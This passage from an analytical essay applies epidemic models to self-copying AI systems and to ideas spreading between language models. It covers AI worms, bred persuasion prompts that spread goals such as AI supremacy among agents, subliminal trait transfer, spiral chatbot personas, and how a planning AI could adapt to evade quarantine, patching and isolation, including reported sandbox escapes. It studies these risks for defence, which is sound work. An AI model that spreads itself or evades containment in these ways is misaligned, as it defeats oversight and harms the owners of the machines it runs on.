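| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | under 3 minutes | about 85 seconds |
| Code Red | 23 minutes | under 8 hours | under 4 hours |
| AI on household devices | 3 days | about 2 months | about 1 month |

With the slower estimate of a 37-minute doubling time, Code Red would have needed a little over 12 hours to reach a million machines. Neither worm actually reached a million, because fewer than a million machines were vulnerable to either.

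The AI system in this example spreads about 30,000 times more slowly than Slammer. Its doubling time is constant, so the ten doublings from a thousand copies to a million would take a month. Defenders who noticed it at a thousand copies would have that month to act, whereas nobody could have done anything about Slammer in the 85 seconds it took to double ten times. But if the AI system stayed hidden for the first month and a half, defenders would have only two weeks before it reached a million copies.

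### A survey of experts

AI could also make ordinary worms more common by helping people write them. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) about this possibility. Each round had only 17 to 21 respondents.

Most survey respondents agreed that the hardest part of making a destructive worm is finding what Halstead and Righetti call an elite exploit. Such an exploit, like EternalBlue, takes control of widely used software over a network without any action by the user. Respondents also considered a scenario in which AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit within three months, and anyone could download the AI without safeguards. In that scenario, their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing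 at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total expected damage per year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

These answers depend on the supposition, which the median expert expected to come true in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because AI models became much better at developing exploits in 2026. The respondents therefore seem to have underestimated the pace of AI progress. That doesn't make their damage estimates wrong, since estimating the damage worms cause and predicting AI progress are different skills.

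The survey also covers little about how AI systems would spread by themselves, because it concerns worms that people release deliberately. An ordinary worm with a new exploit could spread as fast as Slammer did. On present evidence, such a worm may be a larger near-term danger than an AI model that copies itself, because people have already taken all but one of the required steps many times.

### What a forecast would need

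Nobody has measured how quickly people would find and remove unauthorised AI systems, but this would affect how fast they spread. Suppose the three-day doubling time already allows for defenders removing each copy after ten days on average, the detection time that Air and colleagues give for companies. The population then grows by 23% a day and loses 10% a day, so each copy must be making new ones at a rate of 33% a day. If defenders needed only five days, the doubling time would rise to 5.3 days, and reaching a million copies would take three and a half months instead of two. If they needed three days, the population would shrink. Removal could also take much longer than ten days on some devices, since the owner of a cheap television box might never notice a copy running on it.

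The supply of hosts is uncertain too. Slammer could use only about one in 50,000 internet addresses, and an AI model also needs enough memory and processing power. Kimwolf's hijacked devices could hold about 133,000 slow copies, so growth from one copy would use them up after 17 doublings. Copies would probably take longer to find free devices even before then. Better small models would increase the supply, because they could run on devices that are now too weak.

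The rates may change as the system spreads, and this is the hardest thing to allow for. Code Red's K fell by 60% between July and August even though the worm had not changed. With AI, the system itself can also change. Simple repetition raised the success rate of the AgentWorm attack on one model from 54% to 78%, and Guan and colleagues' worm could use newly published flaws. Crawley and Tanaka's equations account for a larger group being more capable, but not for a group of the same size learning from experience.

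Small changes in doubling time add up over the twenty doublings it takes to get from one copy to about a million. If the first doubling takes three days and each later one takes 5% less time than the one before, because copies learn from earlier attempts, the population reaches a million in about 38 days. If each takes 5% more time, because easy targets run out or defenders improve, it takes about 99 days. After three doublings, when there would be only eight copies, the two cases would be less than a day apart.

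## Ideas and behaviours that spread through text, training data and users

Ideas and behaviours can spread between AI models through text. Unlike an AI system that copies itself, they don't need a machine of their own to run on, so nobody has to steal weights or break into a computer for them to spread. Models take up phrases, attitudes and instructions from the text they read, both in training and while running, and can reproduce them in text they write. People also carry that text from one model to another.

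### Memes and Sperber's objection

Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* for an idea, phrase or habit that copies itself from mind to mind. His examples included tunes, catchphrases and ways of making pots. People copy a tune more often if it is easy to hum, whether or not humming it benefits anyone. The psychologist Susan Blackmore later extended the idea to information that machines copy, vary and select without people, which she considers a third replicator after genes and memes. Text that language models write, post and learn from comes close to her description, although people still make many of the choices about what to publish and train on.

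The anthropologist Dan Sperber objects that people rarely copy ideas. Someone who retells a story rebuilds it from the parts they understood, remembered and liked. Sperber counts something as a copy only if the information that makes it resemble the original came from the original. Laughter that spreads around a room fails this test, because everyone already knew how to laugh and the first laugh only set the others off. If most ideas spread like laughter, how well they spread depends on what people are already drawn to, and competition between copies explains little.

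Computers weaken the objection in some cases. A program that copies a file takes every character from the original, so it passes Sperber's test. But the file has no effect until a person or a model reads it, and reading involves interpretation. Training is between copying and interpretation. It adjusts a model to predict the exact words of a text, and models memorise passages that occur often, but they mostly absorb general tendencies and express them in new words.

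Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, measured how much language models change a text as they pass it on. Each model in a chain rephrased the text, continued it or wrote something inspired by it, and the next model worked from the result, for 50 steps. The chains started from 20 texts written by people. For properties such as toxicity and length, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores at the two ends of the chain:

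final score = I + s × initial score

If s is 0, every chain ends at the same value wherever it started, which is the strongest attraction possible. Attraction was stronger with open-ended instructions than with restrictive ones, and stronger for toxicity than for length. These models are now old, but the result fits Sperber's view. When a model had more freedom to rebuild a text, the outcome depended more on the model and less on the original text.

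### Text passed between running models

Attackers use self-copying prompts to try to make AI agents follow hidden or hostile instructions. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked whether beliefs and goals can also spread between agents through open persuasion. They chose two mostly benign beliefs (concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems) and two harmful ones (the dominance of one country and the supremacy of AI over humans).

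The researchers used a simple form of breeding to find wordings that spread. The language model Kimi K2.5 rewrote a set of candidate prompts, they tested each one on other agents, and the best became the starting point for the next round. Kimi saw the scores and was instructed to work out why some prompts did better, so the variation wasn't blind.

In the first experiment, six coding agents shared a project. The researchers gave one of them the bred prompt and allowed it only to send messages. They counted another agent as infected if its memory file clearly promoted the belief at the end. With the whale prompt, agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 began writing software to translate whale calls. Belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Beliefs spread much less when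 the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to persuade the rest.

The second experiment tested longer chains. Two agents exchanged messages and then lost all memory of the conversation, so the belief survived only if the new agent had written it into its files. That agent then met another. If each meeting passes the belief on with probability p, the belief can keep spreading when each infected agent meets more than 1/p others, which is the usual condition that R0 exceeds 1.

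In tests with prompts that asked for an action, such as advertising a cryptocurrency, most infected agents had saved the text in a file that defines their personality and loads at every start. These agents infected the next agent in 55% of meetings, so each would need to meet about two others to infect one on average. Agents that had saved the text elsewhere succeeded in 17% of meetings, mostly because they never brought the subject up, and would need to meet about six.

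Many of the beliefs changed as agents passed them on. A prompt about American dominance turned into remarks about the agents' dependence on Linux computers. One about AI rights kept only the idea of a chain of minds that greet one another. Sperber describes this kind of rebuilding. The share of agents infected did not fall as the original belief faded, because the part about passing something on survived. Breeding the prompts remedied the loss by producing versions that told each agent to send the text word for word.

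Papadopoulos and colleagues also ran four of the action prompts through 20 consecutive meetings without further breeding. All four survived, and some altered versions infected agents more readily than the originals did. The successful changes included softer wording and a growing list of the agents that had passed the text on. So selection occurred among variants written by models that could judge what they were rewriting.

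However, a single paragraph warning agents about self-spreading ideas made them almost immune. The researchers then evolved more than 150 prompts over 15 rounds to overcome the warning, and none spread beyond one agent. General ability is a poor guide to resistance. In the tests with action prompts, Sonnet 4.6 was immune and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly so, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Haiku 4.5.

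Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked for successful cases in 1.4 million posts made up to March 2026 on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They found about 2,000 posts that tried to start something of this kind. In the most prominent case, seven accounts posting in sync wrote most of the posts, and the other agents stopped soon after those seven did. The search began with keywords such as "repost this", so it could have missed ideas that spread without an explicit request to copy them. The results are still fairly good evidence that open appeals to copy a message did not spread far on Moltbook.

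### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a trait spreads from one model to another through text that doesn't mention it. They told one model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers, then trained a second model on the rest. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.

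Their explanation requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model, the trained model that a developer adapts further. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by roughly JΔ, where J records how much each output responds to each weight. A training step of size η that moves the student's outputs towards the teacher's changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own is:

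Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²

A square cannot be negative, so a small imitation step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. The argument no longer holds if the student has different starting weights, because its J is then different.

Most later work also finds that a shared base model matters a great deal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that skills can pass this way too. A student model got better at counting letters after training on unrelated answers from a teacher that was good at it, but a student from another model family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. Direct training raised the second student's score to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task.

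Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the condition has exceptions. They trained many small student models on number lists and counted those that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
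| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The medians leave out the students that showed no clear effect, so the typical gain between different models was even smaller. Transfer was more reliable when the student wrote the text itself and learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next word. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Developers increasingly train models this way, so it may matter more in practice than the result with numbers. It is also easier to explain, because the teacher's probabilities can include words for bears, and removing animal names from the training signal greatly reduced the effect.

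Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, consider the effect fragile. LoRA is a training method that leaves a model's weights fixed and learns a small addition to them. The effect disappeared in their experiments when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. They trained one student under an instruction that called it ChatGPT. It named the wolf 98% of the time when tested with the same instruction, but 1% of the time when the test instruction called it Qwen. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a very small model, so LoRA isn't strictly necessary. The results from Nief and colleagues are still a good reason to doubt that a trait would survive several rounds of training under changing conditions.

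Subliminal learning passes Sperber's test better than most human culture does, because a teacher model that prefers cats produces students that prefer cats. But the copying is uneven. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in eight new kinds of task, but when the task was summarising text, a preference for whales passed on almost every time and a preference for giraffes not at all. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's preference for one colour could also strengthen the student's preference for related colours.

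A teacher model's preference for owls is also not a replicator in the full sense, because it doesn't make developers more likely to train on the teacher's output. Developers choose a teacher for its ability or price, and the student model picks up its other traits too, much as a neutral gene becomes common when it sits next to a useful one. A harmful trait could spread widely in this way without being selected for.

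### An epidemic model of contaminated training data

When models train on text from other models for several generations, their output becomes less varied and less accurate, which researchers call model collapse. Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, treats this as an epidemic in two populations, AI models and collections of training text. Models trained on too much AI-written text contaminate the collections, which then affect the next models trained on them.

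Let D stand for the text collections and M for the models. In each population, S is the number still clean, I the number contaminated and N the total. The contaminated numbers change as follows:

dI_D/dt = β_D S_D I_M/N_M − (γ_D + μ_D)I_D

dI_M/dt = β_M S_M I_D/N_D − (γ_M + μ_M)I_M

The rates β measure how easily contamination passes to each population. The rates γ measure how fast people filter the text or retrain the models, and the rates μ how fast old ones go out of use. These equations give:

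R0 = √(β_D β_M / ((γ_D + μ_D)(γ_M + μ_M)))

The square root appears because each cycle of contamination has two steps, from text to model and back to text. Malaria has the same two-step cycle, between people and mosquitoes.

Wang's three scenarios give R0 values of 1.10, 2.62 and 6.63. In the middle scenario, filtering removes contamination from text at a rate of 0.099 per month. If nothing else changed, that rate would have to be about eight times as high, or 0.8, to bring R0 down to 1. Wang makes clear that these figures are illustrations, not measurements. The filtering rate, for example, is the share of AI text that detectors catch multiplied by the share of platforms that use them, which gives a proportion rather than a monthly rate.

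Wang also ran 192 training chains with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. As contamination increased, the share of distinct word pairs in the output fell from 0.68 to 0.38. This supports the claim that contaminated text does damage, but the experiment didn't measure how fast contamination moves between real companies' models. Because the equations treat all AI-written text alike, they can describe a general loss of quality but can't predict which ideas would become more common.

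### Spiral personas

Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) collects cases in which chatbot personas spread mainly through people. In long conversations, some chatbots took on what Lopez calls spiral personas, characters that claimed to be self-aware, wrote mystical texts about spirals and recursion, and encouraged their users to help more of them appear. Users posted "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", longer records for reviving a particular one. Many also posted manifestos, often with the stated aim of getting them into the training data of future models.

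Lopez found almost nothing of this kind before January 2025 and a sharp rise at the start of April. Nearly all cases began with GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. Activity fell in August, when OpenAI withdrew the model for a few days. The effects on users varied greatly, and psychosis was uncommon, but Lopez judged most of the relationships harmful because the personas reinforced false beliefs.

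Lopez read hundreds of Reddit accounts, perhaps thousands, by hand. This was a reasonable way to find out what was happening, but Lopez gives no counts, so nobody can check claims about "most" cases. Lopez lists heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but did not compare affected users with similar users who were unaffected. Searching public posts also favours people who post a lot and misses anyone who had the same experience but kept it private, so the survey probably makes the personas look better at spreading than they are.

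It is also unclear how much of a persona comes from the seed. Lopez tried a few seeds on a later version of ChatGPT, and about half worked. But some users were upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts, which Lopez takes as a sign that the themes arose independently. One reader compared the seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. Hardly any information passes between them, because the second protein could already take that shape. If seeds work like this, they are closer to Sperber's laughter than to a virus. Giving the same seed to several models, and different seeds to the same model, would help show whether personas depend more on the seed or the model.

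### What parasitology predicts

Lopez treats the persona as the agent and the model as the material it lives in. Douglas (2026) argues in *Persona Parasitology* that the replicator is the pattern of information that can persist in both models and people, and that the persona is only a symptom of it. On this view, a persona might sincerely want to help its user while the pattern that produces it spreads at the user's expense. Patterns that produce personas in apparent distress might spread more, because people try to help the personas.

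Douglas applies the trade-off theory of virulence to four routes of transmission.

| Route | Biological parallel | Expected harm to users |
|---|---|---|
| A long private relationship with one user | close contact | low, because the user has to keep coming back |
| A user who promotes the persona online | an insect that carries a disease | higher, because the user only has to keep posting |
| Text that enters training data | survival outside the host | potentially highest, because the user only has to upload it |
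| Messages between AI systems | close contact between AI systems | unclear, because nothing selects against harming people |

The prediction for training data is the least secure, because comparisons between pathogens give conflicting results on whether the more durable ones are deadlier. Harmful text gains no advantage merely because nothing selects against it, so a text could become common in training data without harming anyone. Feedback is also slow, because the text a model produces can reinforce a pattern only once the next model is trained on it.

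Douglas made four predictions. Within about a year, distinct variants should specialise in different routes of transmission. Features that help them spread, such as a wish for continuity and calls for AI rights, should persist, while spirals and other decoration change. If AI companies suppress the personas, subtler ones should appear within months. Douglas is least sure of the fourth prediction, that cases should divide into very mild and very harmful ones, with fewer in between.

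The experiments in *Mind Viruses* bear on the second prediction, although they were not designed to test it. Themes of consciousness or persistence appeared in 99% of the successful bred prompts, which fits the prediction. But they also appeared in 96% of the prompts that Kimi wrote before any selection, so selection can't be the main reason for them. Other models produced similar themes when asked to write such prompts. Calls for AI rights did less well than Douglas expected, since they disappeared from the chain that began with them and the chain continued without them.

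The 15 rounds of breeding against a warning produced no effective evasion, which is mild evidence against the third prediction, though a real population of users and models would be far larger and more varied. For the first prediction, Douglas proposed checking in late 2026 and said that finding the phenomenon as uniform as before would be evidence against strong selection. A proper check would require counts of personas by route, and Lopez's survey does not provide a baseline.

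Douglas also lists reasons the comparison might fail. Ideas can recombine much more freely than a parasite's genes, companies replace models within months, and a model may be able to reason about how to spread. If it can, its adaptation would be strategic, and parasitology would be a poor guide to it.

### Whether people pass texts on for their content

In a reply to Lopez, the blogger nostalgebraist objected that describing the behaviour as parasitism leaves out what the users believe. Someone who thinks a conscious being is in trouble, and that posting its words would help, has an ordinary, kind reason to post them, even if those beliefs are badly mistaken. Calling this infection is like describing Christianity as a text that makes people build churches, without mentioning that Christians think it is true.

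Another reader answered that variants in which the AI claims to be conscious and deserving of rights will spread better whether or not the claims are true. Nostalgebraist accepted that truth might not matter but pointed out that this answer relies on psychology, because such claims spread only if people tend to believe them and act on them. Without an account of what people tend to believe and act on, nobody can predict which texts will spread. This seems right, and it is close to Sperber's objection. Lopez reports that people most often broke away when the AI told too blatant a lie, which also suggests that the spread depended largely on belief.

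Lopez replied that good motives don't settle whether a relationship is parasitic, since an ant infected with a fungus might feel happy to climb. That is a fair point about harm, but a user can examine what a chatbot says and stop believing it, which the ant can't do with its urge to climb. Some AI agents can also resist. In *Mind Viruses*, some agents refused a prompt because they recognised it as a worm, and agents that had received the warning sometimes persuaded infected ones to delete the worm.

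These cases therefore don't fit the strict definition of agentless harm. The texts have no goals, but the people who post them do, and the agents may. These people and agents are more like the rats that destroy an island's birds while looking for food. A user can want to help one persona without wanting thousands of other people to neglect their friends and work for their own personas, and the persona doesn't need to want that either.

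## Whether defences against blind replicators would contain an AI that plans

A short warning can make AI agents almost immune to self-spreading ideas, and vaccines, patches and quarantine have stopped many other replicators that have no goals. Each of these defences relies on some feature of the replicator staying the same, or changing only slowly, while people respond. An AI system that understood a defence might deliberately change the feature that the defence relies on.

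### Immunity and the eradication of smallpox

Estimates of smallpox deaths in the twentieth century range from 300 million, in *40 Years without Smallpox*, to 400 million, in Meyer, Ehmann and Smith's *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* (2020). In the 1950s about 50 million people caught the disease each year, according to *Digitization of Historical Data from Somalia’s Last Smallpox Outbreaks 1976-1977*. The World Health Assembly, which governs the WHO, resolved in 1959 to eradicate smallpox and stepped up the effort in 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Rinderpest, a cattle disease, is the only other disease people have eradicated.

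According to *The Role of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs*, the smallpox programme aimed to vaccinate 80% of the people in each country. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, put the R0 of smallpox between 4 and 10. At those values, 75% to 90% of people must be immune to stop the disease spreading, so 80% coverage would have stopped it in some places but not others.

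Health workers made up the difference by concentrating on the people most likely to catch smallpox next. They searched for new cases, isolated the patients, and vaccinated and quarantined their close contacts, a method called ring vaccination. Foege (1998), in *Confronting emerging infections*, recalls that the campaign in West and Central Africa switched to this method after a year and a half of mass vaccination. The campaign met its five-year deadline for ending transmission in 20 countries and finished under budget.

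Meyer and colleagues attribute the eradication of smallpox largely to properties of the virus and the vaccine. No animal carries smallpox, so the virus could not return from the wild, and it doesn't lie dormant in people who seem healthy. Its rash is easy to recognise, so health workers knew whose contacts to vaccinate, and a single dose of vaccine gave long-lasting protection. The virus also changes slowly because it copies its DNA accurately, and samples from 47 places were closely related. In the 18 years between the announcement of the eradication campaign and the last case, it did not acquire an animal host or a milder rash.

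A software patch protects a computer from a worm much as a vaccine protects a person from a virus. *Internet Quarantine*, by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, reports that it took 16 days after Code Red appeared for most vulnerable machines to be patched, and thousands still lacked the patch six weeks later. A patched machine was permanently safe from Code Red because every copy used the same flaw, but patching would not work this well against a worm that could find another way in.

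### Quarantine and early detection

Isolating people when they fall ill prevents only the infections they would have caused afterwards. Let θ be the share of transmission that happens before symptoms appear or from people who never have any, and let e be the share of later transmission that isolation prevents. Fraser and colleagues show that the reproduction number becomes:

R = R0 × (1 − e(1 − θ))

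If isolation is perfect and immediate, e is 1 and R is R0 × θ. The outbreak then ends if θ is less than 1/R0, meaning each person infects fewer than one other before symptoms appear. Fraser and colleagues estimated θ at less than 11% for SARS, up to 20% for smallpox and 30% to 50% for influenza. The table uses values within these ranges, with an R0 of 2 for influenza, as in most estimates for 1918.

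| Disease | R0 | θ | R with perfect isolation | R if isolation is 90% effective | R if it is 75% effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 3 | 10% | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| Smallpox | 6 | 10% | 0.6 | 1.14 | 1.95 |
| Influenza | 2 | 40% | 0.8 | 0.92 | 1.1 |

SARS spreads more easily than influenza in this example, but it is easier to stop because its patients fall ill before they infect many people. Containing smallpox requires almost perfect isolation, which helps explain why health workers also vaccinated patients' contacts. The calculation treats θ as a fixed property of the disease, except that delays in isolating patients raise it.

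For worms, Moore and colleagues simulated two kinds of quarantine. A blocklist cuts off each infected machine once someone detects the infection. A copy of Code Red making ten attempts a second finds a new machine to infect about every 20 minutes, so the blocklist has to act within 20 minutes to keep each machine from infecting more than one other. A filter blocks any message that contains the worm's code. Detecting one copy is enough to stop all of them, and defenders have two hours to respond.

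To limit a worm ten times as fast to 10% of vulnerable machines, a blocklist would have to act within 3 minutes and a filter within 18, even if every network used them. If only the 100 largest internet providers installed the filter, they would cover about 99% of the routes between vulnerable machines, but the worm would still reach at least 18% of the machines. All these figures assume that the worm keeps the same speed and that its copies look alike. If each copy looked different, the filter would work no better than the blocklist.

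Early detection matters more for slow invasions than for worms that spread in hours. Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues (2012), in *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns*, analysed 173 campaigns against introduced plants, invertebrates and plant diseases, of which 50.9% succeeded. Campaigns were more likely to succeed if they began within four years of someone noticing the problem and before the species had spread far. The evidence on delay is weaker than the evidence on extent, because the same team's earlier analysis of 136 campaigns found that only the extent of the infestation was clearly related to success.

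*Successful Eradication of the Asian Longhorn Beetle, Anoplophora glabripennis, from North-Eastern Italy* cites a study of 53 infestations that put the chance of eradication at about 50% for areas of 0.1 to 1 hectare and 25% for areas of 100 to 1,000 hectares. *Management inputs, site conditions, and fire history shape outcomes* suggests that people are unlikely to eradicate invasive plants from even one hectare, but most of its cases involved species that were already widespread and could presumably return from nearby land. Early detection depends on a small population being easy to find and not becoming harder to find because people are looking for it.

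### Diversity, removal of hosts and natural enemies

In 1970 most of the maize in the United States shared a genetic trait that seed companies used to make hybrid seed more cheaply. A variant of a leaf fungus did especially well on plants with this trait and destroyed about 15% of the national crop. Farmers largely avoided a repeat by planting other varieties. If four types of host are equally common and mixed together, a replicator that can use only one type has a quarter of the R0 it would have if all hosts were that type, so an R0 of 3 would fall to 0.75. Diversity works this way only if the replicator cannot easily switch between types.

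People can also stop an outbreak by removing the hosts. *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics* notes that tracing and quarantine had worked against smallpox and SARS but failed against foot-and-mouth disease in Britain. The government ended the 2001 epidemic by having more than 6 million animals killed, many of them healthy but on or near farms linked to an outbreak. Some epidemiologists think it killed far more than necessary. Removal works if the replicator can't leave the area first or live in something people are unwilling to destroy. For a self-copying AI, the equivalent would be switching off computers, and people might hesitate to switch off a hospital's or a bank's.

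Biological control uses a pest's natural enemy against it. By the mid-1920s prickly pear, a cactus from the Americas, covered about 24 million hectares of eastern Australia. In 1926 scientists released a moth from Argentina whose caterpillars eat the plant, and within about seven years the caterpillars had destroyed most of it. The same moth now threatens native cacti in North America. The cane toad, also introduced for biological control, did not control the beetles it was meant to eat. A natural enemy works well only if it prefers its target to everything else and keeps up with any changes in it.

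Someone tried the same idea against a computer worm in August 2003. The Welchia worm broke into machines that were infected with the Blaster worm or vulnerable to it, deleted Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch. Its searches for more machines clogged networks, including those of Air Canada and the US Navy. Welchia did what its maker apparently wanted on each machine, but its spread still did harm, much as the Morris worm's had.

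### What blind adaptation can and cannot do

Influenza evades immunity without planning. Antibodies from an infection or a vaccine bind to proteins on the surface of the virus. The virus makes many copying errors, and some change these proteins enough that the antibodies bind less well. Viruses with such changes can infect people who are immune to other strains, so they become more common. The WHO therefore reviews the recommended vaccine strains twice a year, months before the flu season they are for. In the United States, the vaccine reduced the risk of a doctor's visit for influenza by about 60% in the winter of 2010–11 but only 19% in 2014–15, when the main virus had changed after the vaccine strains were chosen.

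Bacteria adapt to antibiotics by the same process, though they can also pass resistance genes directly to one another. At one London hospital, the share of *Staphylococcus aureus* infections that resisted penicillin rose from 14% in 1946 to 59% in 1948. Resistant bacteria existed before doctors used the drug widely, and they had more room to spread once it killed the others. Resistance of all kinds directly caused an estimated 1.27 million deaths in 2019.

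Blind adaptation is much less likely to succeed when it needs two changes at once. Suppose one bacterium in 100 million resists drug A, and one in 100 million resists drug B through a separate mutation. An infection of a billion bacteria would contain about ten that resist A, and drug A alone would let those ten take over. The chance that it contains a bacterium resistant to both is about one in ten million. This is why doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs together. If they gave the drugs one after another, the survivors of the first could multiply and produce mutants resistant to the second.

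The bacteria cannot prepare for drug B while they are exposed only to drug A, because selection depends on what has already affected survival. For the same reason, they don't respond when a hospital announces a change of drugs. Some pathogens lie dormant, but not because they expect a vaccination campaign to run out of money.

The hosts of a blind replicator can react to a planned measure before it takes effect, even though the replicator cannot. When news of the coming lockdown in Lombardy leaked on 7 March 2020, some people hurried to catch trains out of Milan, and some of them may have been carrying the virus. Even for a blind replicator, it can therefore be wrong to assume that the rate of spread will stay the same once a measure becomes known.

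Isolation can also favour variants that are harder to isolate. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* describes how hospitals isolated patients faster as the outbreak went on, so a larger share of the remaining infections probably came from people with few symptoms. If differences in symptoms were partly due to the virus, selection would raise θ over many generations of infection, whereas a replicator that could plan would not need those generations to become harder to isolate.

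### A replicator that chooses after seeing the defence

The reproduction number R(d, b) depends on the defence d that people use and the way b that the replicator behaves. In the models of epidemics and worms, b is fixed, so a defence works if R(d, b) is below 1. A planner can observe d and choose the b that gives the highest R, so a defence contains it only if R(d, b) is below 1 for every b it can choose.

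With the values given above for SARS, an R0 of 3 and a θ of 10%, isolation that is 90% effective reduces a replicator's R to 0.57. If the replicator responded by spreading more slowly but mostly before anyone could notice it, with an R0 of 2.4 and a θ of 60%, the same isolation would leave R at about 1.5 and the outbreak would grow. If raising θ to 60% had instead halved the original R0, R would be 0.96 and the defence would hold. The strength of the strategic argument therefore depends on how much a planner gives up by avoiding a defence, and the ability to plan doesn't reduce that loss to zero.

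Terrorism researchers have long considered this problem. Brown and Cox's *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) describes an attacker who can try plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either plan would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from each plan to 200,000. If the attacker simply picks the plan more likely to succeed, guarding against B saves an expected 540,000 lives and guarding against both saves 480,000.

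But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, and will switch to A if it would not, guarding against B still saves 540,000 lives, while guarding against both now saves 576,000. The best defence has changed because of what the attacker can learn, even though the defender knows no more about either plan than before. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) reaches a similar conclusion. It recommends concentrating resources where they do the most good when the threat is chance, but spreading them to limit the damage at the most vulnerable sites when the threat is a strategist.

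Brown and Cox also point out that an attacker can wait until success is likely, and that a ranking of likely attacks can become wrong if attackers read it and avoid those at the top. Their examples are simple and invented, so they show that such failures are possible but not how often they happen. But they cover waiting for a better chance and responding to what people say they will do, two of the things that blind adaptation can't do.

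Unlike a virus, a planner can also be deterred. If the attacker in the example can research both plans, the chance of any attack falls to 72%, because it does not attempt plans it knows will fail. Visible defences might similarly keep an AI agent from trying to escape. This helps defenders, but it also makes a period without attacks harder to interpret. Smallpox has probably gone if no one has caught it for several years, but an AI agent that has behaved well for that long may just have lacked a good opportunity.

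The worm that Guan and colleagues described in June 2026 is the best available evidence that even limited planning by a replicator weakens patching, a standard defence. The worm devised an attack for each machine, so if every machine in a network has a different weakness, patching one weakness protects only one machine.

Differences between machines also gave less protection than they do against ordinary worms. The AI worm spread across Linux computers, Windows computers and small connected devices, but it had more trouble with Windows and with web applications, probably because its model had learned less about handling them through typed commands. These differences still slowed the worm, but they might slow a worm with a better model less. The test network had no active defenders for the worm to adapt to, so the experiment supports the argument about patching much more than the argument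 about quarantine.

### Replies to the argument

Some critics think planning takes too many resources to go unnoticed. A virus particle carries almost nothing, whereas a capable AI model needs expensive hardware and leaves signs of heavy use. Guan and colleagues' worm partly supports this view. It queried its model hundreds of times per target and took about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network, while Slammer reached 90% of its targets in ten minutes. Guan and colleagues' worm also left recognisable traces, but they had deliberately not designed it to hide, so a hostile worm might leave fewer.

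Five days is still less than the ten that Air and colleagues say companies typically take to detect a break-in. In Fortune's *A new AI powered computer worm* (2026), the security specialist Gary McGraw says that small open-weight models are now good enough to run a worm. That seems right for an undefended network. The resource argument is much stronger for an AI that could outwit a whole security team, because the models that plan best are also the largest. The argument will get weaker as small models improve.

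Defenders can use AI too, and they can inspect their own systems openly and repair a flaw permanently, while an intruder has to keep finding new ones. Halstead and Righetti asked experts and forecasters what would happen if developers gave trusted defenders a powerful model four months before anyone could download it. The median respondent in each group expected this to reduce the risk from destructive worms, but respondents disagreed a lot about how much, and several doubted that four months would be enough.

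WannaCry gives some support to those doubts. It spread through machines whose owners had not installed a patch released about two months earlier, so finding flaws faster would not have helped them. AI could also help to test and install patches, which might matter more. But many organisations delay updates because they can't risk interrupting a hospital ward or a production line, and an attacker's AI doesn't have that constraint.

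A third reply is that isolation works however well the intruder plans. If a computer is not connected to any other, even a very capable program cannot send a copy of itself over the network, so R is zero for every behaviour b. Less drastic barriers also help. In the AI worm experiment, every machine could reach every other, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. Dividing the network into compartments and checking permission for every request would have limited how far each copy could go.

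This is the best of the replies, but it holds only if the isolation has no gaps. People carried Stuxnet into a plant that had no internet connection, and OpenAI's agents got out of their sandboxes through a previously unknown flaw. An AI system that cannot affect anything outside its machine is also of little use to developers, so they add connections. A planner could try to exploit each of these connections, while a virus could use them only by chance.

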